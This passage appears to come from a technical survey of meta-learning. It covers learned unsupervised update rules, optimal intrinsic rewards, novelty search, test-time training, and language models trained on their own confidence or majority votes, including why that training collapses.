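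*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a network's ability to carry out an algorithm doesn't show that training will lead it to do so. Later work has proved that in the simplest case, a single layer of simplified attention, taking one step of gradient descent gives the lowest possible training loss.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers do run an optimisation method, but a second-order one rather than gradient descent. A second-order method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, so it needs fewer steps. Another proposal is that transformers perform Bayesian inference, weighing possible explanations of the examples in the prompt.

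These accounts mostly concern small networks and problems with a known best solution. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) is part of a separate dispute over whether gradient descent also explains what large pretrained language models do. There is a simpler explanation for why many prompts work. GPT-3 had already learned a good deal of French from its training text, so a few translations may only have indicated which familiar task to perform. That would not explain how a model learns the meanings of invented words, or a new relation between numbers, from a prompt. The regression experiments show that a learning algorithm can arise inside a transformer, but they are weak evidence that chatbots use the same one.

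### Counting loops and naming signals

"Unsupervised" refers to the signal a loop receives, and "learning to learn" refers to the number of loops. K-means and the original taxi program each have one loop, but K-means receives no external feedback, while the taxi program learns from labels. In a system with two loops, each loop may or may not receive external feedback, so there are four combinations.

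In its usual form, MAML has labels in both loops, while GPT-3 and the rule developed by Metz and colleagues each have feedback in only one. TTT-E2E, a recent language-modelling method described in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), has no feedback in either loop.

| | Outer loop with external feedback | Outer loop without external feedback |
|---|---|---|
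| **Inner loop with external feedback** | MAML for image recognition: labelled examples in both loops | GPT-3 with examples in its prompt: answers in the prompt, next-word prediction in training |
| **Inner loop without external feedback** | Metz and colleagues' update rule: unlabelled data inside, classification with labels outside | TTT-E2E: next-word prediction in both loops |

Researchers who regard next-word prediction as supervised learning would move GPT-3 and TTT-E2E to the left-hand column, and TTT-E2E would also move up.

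*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, makes the same separation for the two mixed cases, which it calls supervised learning of an unsupervised learner and unsupervised learning of a supervised learner. They are easy to confuse because a developer who mentions only one of the loops could truthfully describe either system as learning without labels.

### A label-free rule shaped by labels

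Metz and colleagues wanted to close the gap between unsupervised objectives and what people later want from a model. To illustrate this gap, they trained a network to compress and reconstruct small pictures and regularly tested how well its representations helped classify them. The network kept improving on the unsupervised objective, but after a certain point classification accuracy fell sharply.

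They therefore had an outer loop learn the unsupervised rule. The inner loop trains an ordinary neural network, the base model, by repeating the update

φₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ; θ)

where φ stands for the base model's parameters, x for a batch of unlabelled data and θ for the parameters of the rule U. There is no inner loss. Each artificial neuron in the base model has a copy of one small network, which takes in the neuron's activity and signals from the layer above, and produces the signals that determine how the neuron's connections change. Because all the copies share the same θ, the rule works for a base model of any size.

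The outer objective does use labels. At intervals during the inner loop, the program takes the base model's representations of a few labelled examples and fits a simple linear classifier to them. It then measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the correct labels on a second set of examples, and gradient descent changes θ to reduce the total of these distances:

θ* = argmin E[Σₜ M(φₜ)]

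M is the classification error, and the average is over many tasks. The tasks came from two collections of photographs and a set of printed characters, all reduced to at most 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers shuffled the pixels into a new order for each task so that the rule couldn't rely on which pixels were neighbours. The outer loop took about eight days on 512 parallel workers and made roughly 200,000 updates to θ.

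Metz and colleagues then applied the rule to two unfamiliar sets of pictures, handwritten digits and items of clothing. With ten labelled examples per class for the final classifier, the rule outperformed both the reconstruction method and a network trained directly on the same examples. They had developed the rule on networks of two to five layers with up to 512 neurons per layer, but it also worked with 11 layers and with 10,000 neurons per layer.

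The rule even transferred to text to some extent. After the outer loop had trained for 30 hours on pictures alone, the rule improved the classification of film reviews by almost 10% compared with an untrained network, though accuracy was still low. After 200 hours this advantage was gone, while performance on unfamiliar pictures was still improving. Metz and colleagues call this meta-overfitting, meaning that the outer loop had fitted the rule too closely to the kind of data it trained on.

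After training, anyone can apply the rule to new data without labels, so the inner loop is unsupervised. But human guidance shaped the rule, because labels determined all 200,000 updates that produced it. Similarly, the simulated animal's own learning rule never used its fitness score, but that score determined which rewards it learned from.

### Making up the tasks

MAML and the method of Metz and colleagues both need many labelled tasks for the outer loop. Unsupervised meta-learning tries to generate those tasks from unlabelled data. Hsu, Levine and Finn (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning*, did this for pictures with a method called CACTUs, which works as follows:

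1. An existing unsupervised method turns each picture into a representation.
2. K-means divides the representations into 500 clusters. The program repeats this up to 100 times, stretching the representation differently each time, so that it gets many different groupings.
3. To make a task, the program picks one grouping and a few of its clusters, and treats the clusters as if they were classes.
4. MAML, or another meta-learning method, trains on these tasks with one example from each cluster.

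Some clusters matched categories that people use, and one collected pictures of white hats. Others made no sense or reflected flaws in the images. The researchers then tested the result on human-defined tasks with real labels and new classes. The table gives the accuracy for handwritten characters and small photographs.

| Method | Characters: 5 classes, 1 example each | Characters: 20 classes, 1 example each | Photographs: 5 classes, 1 example each | Photographs: 5 classes, 50 examples each |
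|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 52.5% | 24.9% | 27.6% | 59.6% |
| Linear classifier on the original representation | 61.1% | 43.2% | 29.4% | 65.3% |
| MAML on clustered tasks | 68.8% | 48.1% | 39.9% | 69.6% |
| MAML on tasks made from real labels | 94.5% | 84.6% | 46.8% | 75.5% |

Training on made-up tasks gave better results than using the representation that produced those tasks. Results without labels were moderately worse than results with labels for photographs, and far worse for characters, especially with 20 classes. Hsu and colleagues expect some gap to remain, because people who design training tasks by hand make them resemble the tests.

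The quality of the made-up tasks matters a great deal. When the program assigned pictures to classes at random, accuracy on five-class character tasks fell to 26%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing and about half of what training from scratch achieved. The examples in a random class have nothing in common, so the inner loop has nothing to learn. Forming the classes by clustering raw pixels gave only 31%.

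*Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to agents. Each skill that DIAYN discovers becomes a task, and DIAYN's classifier supplies the reward. MAML then learns a starting policy that adapts quickly to these rewards.

The experiments used a simulated moving point, a simulated two-legged running robot and a simulated four-legged robot. In all three, the agent learned new tasks faster than both an agent that started from scratch and one that had first explored for novelty. With the point and the two-legged robot, it also matched an agent that had practised on hand-designed tasks, but with the four-legged robot the hand-designed tasks gave better results. Hand-designed tasks that didn't fit the later test often gave worse results than the automatically generated ones. Even rewards from a classifier with random parameters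 helped in some cases, which suggests that part of the benefit came from practising in the same environment.

Gupta and colleagues also worked out what an agent should practise if it doesn't know which tasks are coming. Suppose the goal is in one of two rooms and the agent can check one room per attempt. If it chooses each room half the time, it needs two attempts on average, wherever the goal is. If it knew that the goal was in the left room 80% of the time, the best fixed probabilities would be proportional to the square roots of the two chances, or two thirds for the left room and one third for the right, and the average would drop to 1.8 attempts. But if the goal were actually in the right room 80% of the time, the same search would take 2.7 attempts. An agent that wants the best worst-case guarantee should therefore prepare for all goals equally. Their proof assumes that every action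 has a predictable result and that the agent gets no reward until it finds the goal.

Both methods make assumptions about future tasks. For Hsu and colleagues, the later tasks must be to classify pictures from the same source into no more than a known number of classes. For Gupta and colleagues, the reward may change, but the environment must work the same way. A starting policy for the four-legged robot would be of little use if its legs responded differently to the same commands. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Some assumptions are necessary because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning procedure can be better than others on every possible task.

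A follow-up, *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019), trains the part that proposes tasks together with the part that learns from them, so the tasks change as the agent improves. Its agents also learn from images, whereas those of Gupta and colleagues received exact measurements of their position and movement.

In all of this work, the outer loop uses no human labels or rewards, but people supply them when the system is applied to a real task. Unsupervised meta-learning therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as GPT-3.

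### Next-word prediction in both loops

TTT-E2E, published in December 2025, removes external feedback from the inner loop too. It is meant to help language models use very long texts. In an ordinary transformer, the attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Tandon and colleagues limit attention to the last 8,000 tokens and store the older material in the model's parameters by continuing to train the model while it processes the text.

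In its simplest form, the inner loop takes a gradient step on the surprise of each token:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

W stands for the parameters that change, η is the learning rate and ℓₜ is the loss on token t. The outer loop chooses the starting parameters W₀ to minimise the average loss along the way:

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Ordinary training would use ℓₜ(W₀) instead, the loss of a model that never changes. This is the same difference as between x = +0.6 and x = −0.6 in the two-task example, and it mattered in a small experiment with a transformer that had no attention. Adding the inner loop to an ordinarily trained model helped only slightly, but a model that the outer loop had prepared for the inner loop predicted text almost as well as a model with full attention.

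The full version takes one step per 1,000 tokens, because steps based on single tokens are slow and unstable. It changes only some layers in the last quarter of the network. That quarter also contains a second set of parameters, which stays fixed to protect what the model learned earlier.

Tandon and colleagues tested models with 3 billion parameters on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E kept its advantage over full attention in next-token loss as the texts grew longer, while two other methods that use constant compute per token did worse relative to full attention. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E was 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But most of its advantage in loss came from tokens early in the text, and near the end the two methods had almost the same loss.

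TTT-E2E was far worse than full attention at retrieving details. When a passkey was hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. The inner loop compresses the text into a limited number of parameters, and an arbitrary number does little to help predict the words that follow, so the gradient steps do little to preserve it. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still fail to retrieve the one fact a user needs.

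The source of the inner signal also changes once the model begins to write. TTT-E2E then takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens it generates, learning to predict those tokens.

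## Fitness that selects learners but is not shown to them

Metz and colleagues used labels to develop a learning rule that never receives labels itself. Fitness can similarly shape a learner's rewards without being shown to the learner.

### The best reward function for a given learner

Singh and colleagues turn this idea into an optimisation problem with four parts:

- an agent A, including its learning algorithm and its limitations
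- a set R of reward functions that the agent could use
- a probability distribution P over the environments in which it might have to live
- a fitness function F, which scores a whole life

To test a reward function r, a program draws an environment from P, lets the agent learn there for a lifetime with r as its reward, and applies F to the resulting history h. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

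r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

Suppose half of all environments are wet and half are dry. With one reward function, the agent eats 20 meals in a wet environment and 10 in a dry one. With another, it eats 16 in a wet environment and 18 in a dry one. The averages are 15 and 17, so the search keeps the second reward function, even though the agent eats fewer meals with it in wet environments.

The agent's own learning is the inner loop, and the search over reward functions is the outer loop. The agent can learn facts about its own environment, such as where the food is, but the reward function can only reflect what many environments have in common, such as the fact that eating is useful.

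R must include reward functions that copy the fitness function, for example one point per child if fitness is the number of children, so the optimal reward function cannot do worse on average than the best of these copies. An experiment can show whether the optimal reward function does better, and which events it rewards.

### The boxes experiment

The agent in this experiment lives on a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners contain a box, so there are six possible environments, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats at once. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Every meal adds one to the agent's fitness and stops its hunger for one step.

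The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, b)]

where α is the learning rate, s′ is the new situation and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.

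Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. In one version of the experiment, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so the agent could play but could not yet raise its fitness. The table compares the best reward functions overall with the best of those that distinguished only between having just eaten and being hungry.

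| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best food-only reward | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best food-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
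| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both of the best reward functions encourage the agent to open boxes, which does nothing for fitness unless the agent then eats. When food is available throughout, a half-open box brings a positive reward. When food is available only in the second half, the reward is −0.01, which is still better than the −0.05 the agent otherwise gets at almost every step.

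In both versions, agents with the best reward function ate more over their lives than agents with the best food-only reward. When food appeared halfway through life, the agents with the best reward function already knew the way to the boxes and how to open them. Singh and colleagues point out that these agents ate at a nearly constant rate from then on, while the food-only agents sped up gradually because they still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

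An open box takes 10 steps on average to close, longer than the average walk to the other box, so an agent can eat more by running back and forth. Agents with the best reward function did this, while the food-only agents mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

Even the best food-only rewards include a small penalty for hunger. A simpler reward of zero for hunger did far worse, probably because the penalty makes the agent explore. All the estimates start close to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of −0.01, trying an action once lowers its estimate from 0 to about −0.001, so an untried action looks better. With a reward of zero, the agent has no such reason to try something else.

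The researchers' design choices made this result more likely. They set the closing probability so that running between the boxes would be a good strategy, and they let the reward depend on only a few things, one of which was the state of the boxes. The search found that opening boxes is worth rewarding in a world where all food comes in boxes, but it did not discover a general taste for play.

A search can work with less help of this kind. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs, to write reward functions for the earlier simulation with food and water. The result beat the best of the 3,240 reward functions from the original search. Adding the agent's position as an input improved it slightly more, and adding up to four meaningless random inputs barely slowed the search. These were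 early results on one small problem, but they suggest that a search can identify which features matter without a person choosing them.

### Why a limited learner can need a different reward

If the agent had unlimited time, a stable environment and a learning method that was certain to find the best policy, rewarding only food would be enough. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reason that an agent with a full understanding of how the world works would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Animals don't have that understanding, so it helps them to value eating and sex for their own sake.

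In the boxes experiment, the main limitation is the length of a life. A second experiment handicaps the agent more severely, by limiting its model of the world. The agent is a bird on a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until reaching it. It plans its moves with a learned model of the world, but this model predicts the next moment only from the present one, so it cannot represent which corridors the bird has already checked.

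The reward in this experiment is a weighted sum:

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part is 0.5 if the bird repeats an action after 2 steps, and 0.9 if it repeats it after 10 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating recent actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
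|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for food typically ate one worm and then got stuck, because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, and the next worm never appears there. Even random behaviour was much better. With the best reward, an action that the bird hasn't taken for 10 steps earns 0.89, about six times as much as eating, so the bird keeps checking the corridors in turn even though its model is still wrong.

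Reward shaping, a common technique, would not help here because the bonus has to last. Shaping adds hints to a reward without changing the best policy. It is equivalent to giving the agent different starting estimates, whose effect gradually fades as the agent learns. A hint to open boxes could wear off before the first food arrived, and a hint to explore would wear off even though the bird has to keep exploring all its life.

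These results conflict with the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still think the advice is sound for a person who designs rewards by guesswork, since agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without reaching the real goal. In the boxes experiment, a search through thousands of candidates could discard the rewards that had this effect, a safeguard that a designer who writes only one reward function lacks.

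### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic rewards form a continuum

These experiments are the main evidence for the continuum that Singh and colleagues propose between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. The same search produced rewards for eating and for opening boxes because both raised fitness. The only difference is that eating raises fitness directly, while opening a box raises it through what the agent learns or does next. Singh and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, every primary reward is intrinsic, because even eating and sex only predict reproductive success.

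One objection is that this scale measures how far a reward is from fitness, not how the reward depends on the learner. The bird's bonus depends on its memory, because an action earns less if the bird has taken it recently. The reward for a half-open box stays the same however often the agent has opened one. Both rewards are far from fitness, but if an intrinsic reward is defined as one computed from the learner's own state, only the bird's bonus would count.

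Singh and colleagues could reply that food rewards also depend on an internal state, hunger. That is true of animals, but hunger is a state of the body, not a record of what the animal has learned or done. Singh and colleagues do explain well why the two questions are easy to confuse. An animal's body and memory work much the same wherever it lives, so evolution can produce rewards that depend on them. Many rewards that are only distantly related to fitness will therefore also depend on the animal's internal state. The continuum is a convincing account of where rewards come from, but we still need to ask what a reward depends on while the learner is using it.

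### A loss function that replaces the reward

An outer loop can go further and produce the whole loss function, so that the agent needs no reward while it learns. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) introduced a method of this kind. OpenAI's blog post of the same name compares it to learning the violin, where a beginner can hear whether an attempt sounds right even without a teacher. The method is meant to give an agent a similar sense of progress, built up from related tasks.

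The inner loop trains an agent's policy by gradient descent on a loss that a small neural network computes. In its simplest form, this network receives the agent's recent observations and actions, the policy's probabilities and a signal that an attempt has ended, but not the reward. The outer loop then adjusts the network's parameters θ according to the total reward F that agents collect at the end of their training:

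θ ← θ + δ × (1/(Vσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵥ) εᵥ

Here δ is the step size, V is the number of variants, each εᵥ is a random change and σ sets the size of the changes. Suppose the loss had a single parameter, θ = 2, and σ was 0.1. Random changes of +1 and −1 would then give variants at 2.1 and 1.9. If agents trained with these two losses ended with total rewards of 54 and 50, the estimated slope would be (54 − 50)/(2 × 0.1) = 20, and a step size of 0.01 would move θ to 2.2. The real program used 64 variants and 256 agents at a time, and repeated the procedure 5,000 times, using the ranking of the results instead of the raw totals. For the first 500 rounds, it mixed in an ordinary reward-based loss, whose share fell steadily to zero.

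The researchers tested the finished loss on four simulated tasks. A hopping robot and a walking robot had varying bodies and gravity, and two robot arms had to reach a target whose position they could observe. New agents started with random policies and received no rewards, but they learned faster and ended with higher scores than agents trained with rewards by PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The evolved loss had an advantage in this comparison, because the outer loop had already fitted it to the same family of tasks and the small batches of experience hindered PPO.

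Removing the reward works only if the agent can tell from its observations what it has to do. In another task, some environments rewarded hopping forwards and others rewarded hopping backwards. Only the reward revealed which, so the loss network had to receive it too. The network then trained agents to try both directions before settling on one, while agents trained with PPO often got stuck.

The first version of the loss also stopped working when training ran longer than it had in the outer loop. The hopping robot's performance declined and eventually collapsed. The researchers fixed this by starting the outer loop's agents from randomly chosen policies trained in earlier rounds, and agents then kept improving well past the original limit. A learning rule with no outside reward to correct it may be reliable only for the stage of learning on which the outer loop tested it.

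The evolved loss transferred to some new tasks. Although the outer loop used only targets to the right of a four-legged robot, the loss could still train the robot to reach targets on the left. A MAML policy first walked the wrong way and learned more slowly. But *Evolved Policy Gradients* acknowledges that a loss for walking robots would probably be useless for a game such as Space Invaders, whereas a standard loss works for both. One reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, praised the method's originality but did not consider it clearly better than other kinds of meta-learning.

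*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how the later search for loss functions by Co-Reyes and colleagues dealt with algorithms that scored well by luck. The search regularly removed the oldest candidates rather than the worst, so an algorithm survived only if its copies also did well when used to train new agents.

### Selecting for difference

All of these searches rely on higher scores leading toward a good solution, which they do not always do. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a score deceptive when it leads the search away from the solution. Their example is a woven finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens only when both fingers are pushed further in. A search that scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would reject the one move that works.

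Their alternative, novelty search, keeps whatever behaves differently from what came before. It scores a new candidate x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The μᵢ are those k behaviours, which come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. Suppose robots have stopped at 0, 1 and 5 metres along a corridor, k is 2 and the program uses squared distances. A robot that stops at 2 metres scores (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, while one that stops at 9 metres scores (16 + 64)/2 = 40. High-scoring candidates become the parents of the next candidates.

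Novelty is a fitness score in the sense that it determines which systems the search keeps. But it has no fixed target, and the same behaviour scores lower once others have shown it. The robots never receive the score, and in these experiments they don't learn during their lifetimes. A curiosity reward, by contrast, is given to a single learner while it learns.

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a robot through mazes whose dead ends come close to the goal. They compared three ways of selecting networks: by how novel the robot's final position was, by how close it was to the goal, and at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

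| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve it, while selecting for closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random, because a robot has to pass through places far from the goal to get there. Novelty search also evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those selected for distance walked.

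The choice of what counts as different arguably brings a goal back in. The task was to reach a place, and the researchers measured novelty by place. If they had measured it by the number of turns a robot made, robots could have scored well by spinning on the spot. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure must suit the task, just as a fitness function must. It no longer did when they removed the maze's outer walls. Robots could then score well by wandering off in new directions outside the maze, and novelty search almost always failed.

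Some of their other tests weaken the objection. Recording a robot's position 200 times along its route, instead of only at the end, made no significant difference, and neither did most coarser measures. When the program divided the maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots in the same square as identical, novelty search still found the goal, though it took about three times as long. Measuring behaviour by distance from the goal did hurt performance. That measure treats robots in quite different parts of the maze as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze with it in only 11 of 40 runs. The measure doesn't have to be precise, but all these versions depended on the robot's position, and a person decided that position mattered.

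Some newer systems leave part of this decision to a language model. In OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model proposes new tasks for a simulated robot and writes the code for each environment and its reward. A language model also compares each proposal with similar earlier tasks and rejects it unless it is interestingly different. This can filter out trivial variations, such as moving a wall by a centimetre, that a simple distance measure might count as new. The model learned its standard for what is interesting from text that people wrote, though nobody has to write that standard down.

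## Language models rewarded by their own confidence

The language model in OMNI-EPIC judges tasks for a separate learner, but a language model can also score its own answers and learn from those scores. Developers usually train a model's mathematical reasoning by having it attempt each problem several times and rewarding the attempts whose final answer matches an answer key. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs a known answer for every problem. Since 2025 several groups have dropped the answer key and instead rewarded the model for being confident in what it writes, or for reaching the same answer repeatedly. Both methods rely on models tending to be more confident when they are right.

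### Self-certainty as the reward

Zhao, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. For an answer o to a question q,

self-certainty(o) = (1/|o|) Σᵢ D(U ‖ p(· | q, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁))

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the answer, p gives the model's probabilities for the next token, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the divergence is zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.62 bits, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.99 bits.

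In the main experiments, the model writes seven answers to each problem. The program compares the self-certainty u of each answer with the other six:

A = (u − mean of the seven) / standard deviation of the seven

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. A penalty discourages large changes from the starting model. Developers also use this procedure, called GRPO, with an answer key. An answer key would give seven wrong answers the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them, whereas Intuitor would still make the most confident of the seven more probable.

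Zhao and colleagues trained several models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests reasoning about what a program does.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
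| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 75.1% | 67.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% |
| True answers | 91.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Self-certainty | 92.3% | 77.0% | 30.0% | 56.0% |

In mathematics, rewarding self-certainty brought the smaller model within a few points of the score it reached when rewarded against the answer key, and the larger model scored slightly higher with self-certainty. A random reward badly damaged the 3-billion-parameter model, so further training alone does not explain the gains.

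The programming gains are less reliable. The smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 15.3% to 8.1% when the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. OLMo-2, from another model family, scored 2.8% whether it was trained on self-certainty or true answers. Some of the improvement came from learning to respond in the expected way. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 9% to 53% on MATH500, but before training it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

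### Majority vote as the reward

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, is the method behind the maths model trained on its own majority vote. It looks only at final answers, and with N attempts at a question, the reward for attempt y is

r(y) = 1 if its answer is the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

Suppose four of eight attempts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9. Each attempt that answered 12 gets a reward of 1 because 12 is the most common answer. If the right answer is 15, four wrong attempts get the reward and three right ones get nothing. R-Zero, which writes its own problems, uses the same reward to train its solver.

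TTRL's original experiments trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. According to Zhao and colleagues, this could match training with true answers. When they ran the method on separate training problems (the "most common answer" row in the table), it also matched training with the answer key on MATH500. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which two 8-billion-parameter models were trained for 500 updates each. Averaged over six mathematics tests, one model ended 4.0 points lower when trained with majority voting than with true answers, and the other ended 3.2 points lower.

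### Why voting strengthens what a model already believes

A vote contains no information about the right answer beyond what the model already produces. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Zuo is also the first author of the TTRL paper.

Their analysis treats each update as a compromise between gaining reward and staying close to the current policy πₖ:

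maximise E[r(y)] − β D(π ‖ πₖ)

The number β sets the strength of the second part. The best policy for this objective multiplies the probability of every rewarded attempt by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If p is the current share of attempts that give the majority answer, its new share is

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, so the factor is about 2.718. One wrong answer starts with 40% of the attempts, the right answer with 35%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 25%.

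| | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After 1 update | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After 2 updates | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After 3 updates | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer started only five percentage points behind the majority answer, and three updates have almost eliminated it. If the majority answer had been right, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%.

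These figures are upper bounds. A real gradient step covers only part of the distance to p*, so the same change takes more updates. The theorem of He and colleagues states that the majority answer's share still converges to 100% under two assumptions:

- The most common answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update raises its share, by at least some minimum fraction of the distance to p*.

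In the limit, the model gives only its original majority answer, and the different ways of writing out that answer keep their original relative probabilities. Near the end, if every update reached its upper bound, each would multiply the share of all other answers by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 in the example.

To check the assumptions, the researchers trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 attempts per update. On all four, the majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to above 98% after 50 updates. Ordinary training uses far fewer attempts, often eight. If a wrong answer had a 40% share and the right answer 35%, the right answer would often win a vote of eight by chance, and a few such wins could put it ahead permanently. The first assumption is therefore weakest when two answers are nearly tied.

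The convergence also depends on measuring the divergence from the current policy, which changes with every update. If the objective always measured it from the original model, the majority answer in the example would stop at 64%. But the penalty would have to be strong. He and colleagues tried a penalty with β = 0.005, for which the factor e^(1/β) is about 10^87, and it delayed the failure of training by only about 40 updates.

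The researchers only sketch how the argument extends to other confidence rewards. The sketch covers rewards that are always higher for a more probable answer. Self-certainty is not one of these, because it depends on how concentrated the model's predictions are at each position, and an answer can contain an improbable token where the model gave another token a very high probability. Self-certainty still favours concentrated predictions, so the researchers expect it to have a similar effect.

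### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on the true answers, measuring accuracy on three sets of competition problems and averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

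The researchers then varied the randomness of the model's attempts, the number of attempts per problem, the penalty, and how many updates they made before collecting new attempts. More attempts make a vote more reliable, but they also made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 updates with 32 attempts, while runs with eight or fewer lasted through a whole pass over the data. When the researchers combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes.

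The theorem alone does not explain this collapse. If every problem converged on its original majority answer, the model would be as accurate as a majority vote by the untrained model, which is normally more accurate than that model's single attempts. A collapse therefore means that the majority answers themselves got worse. The theorem treats each problem separately, but in a real model every update changes parameters that all problems share. In an extreme case from another experiment, the researchers took a single round of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from them without collecting new attempts. The model reached complete agreement with itself, and its accuracy on all three tests dropped to zero.

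Training on one problem at a time removes most of this interference. He et al. did this with 25 problems from MATH500, rewarding each attempt by the average log-probability of its tokens instead of by a vote. They tracked the model's default answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident without changing whether this answer was right. In the other three, the answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the two runs that improved, the most confident of the sampled attempts had usually been right from the start.

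How long a model trains before collapsing depends on what it learned beforehand. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by update 200, but a version further trained on worked solutions did not collapse during the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by update 40. Larger models in the same family did not last longer, and Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

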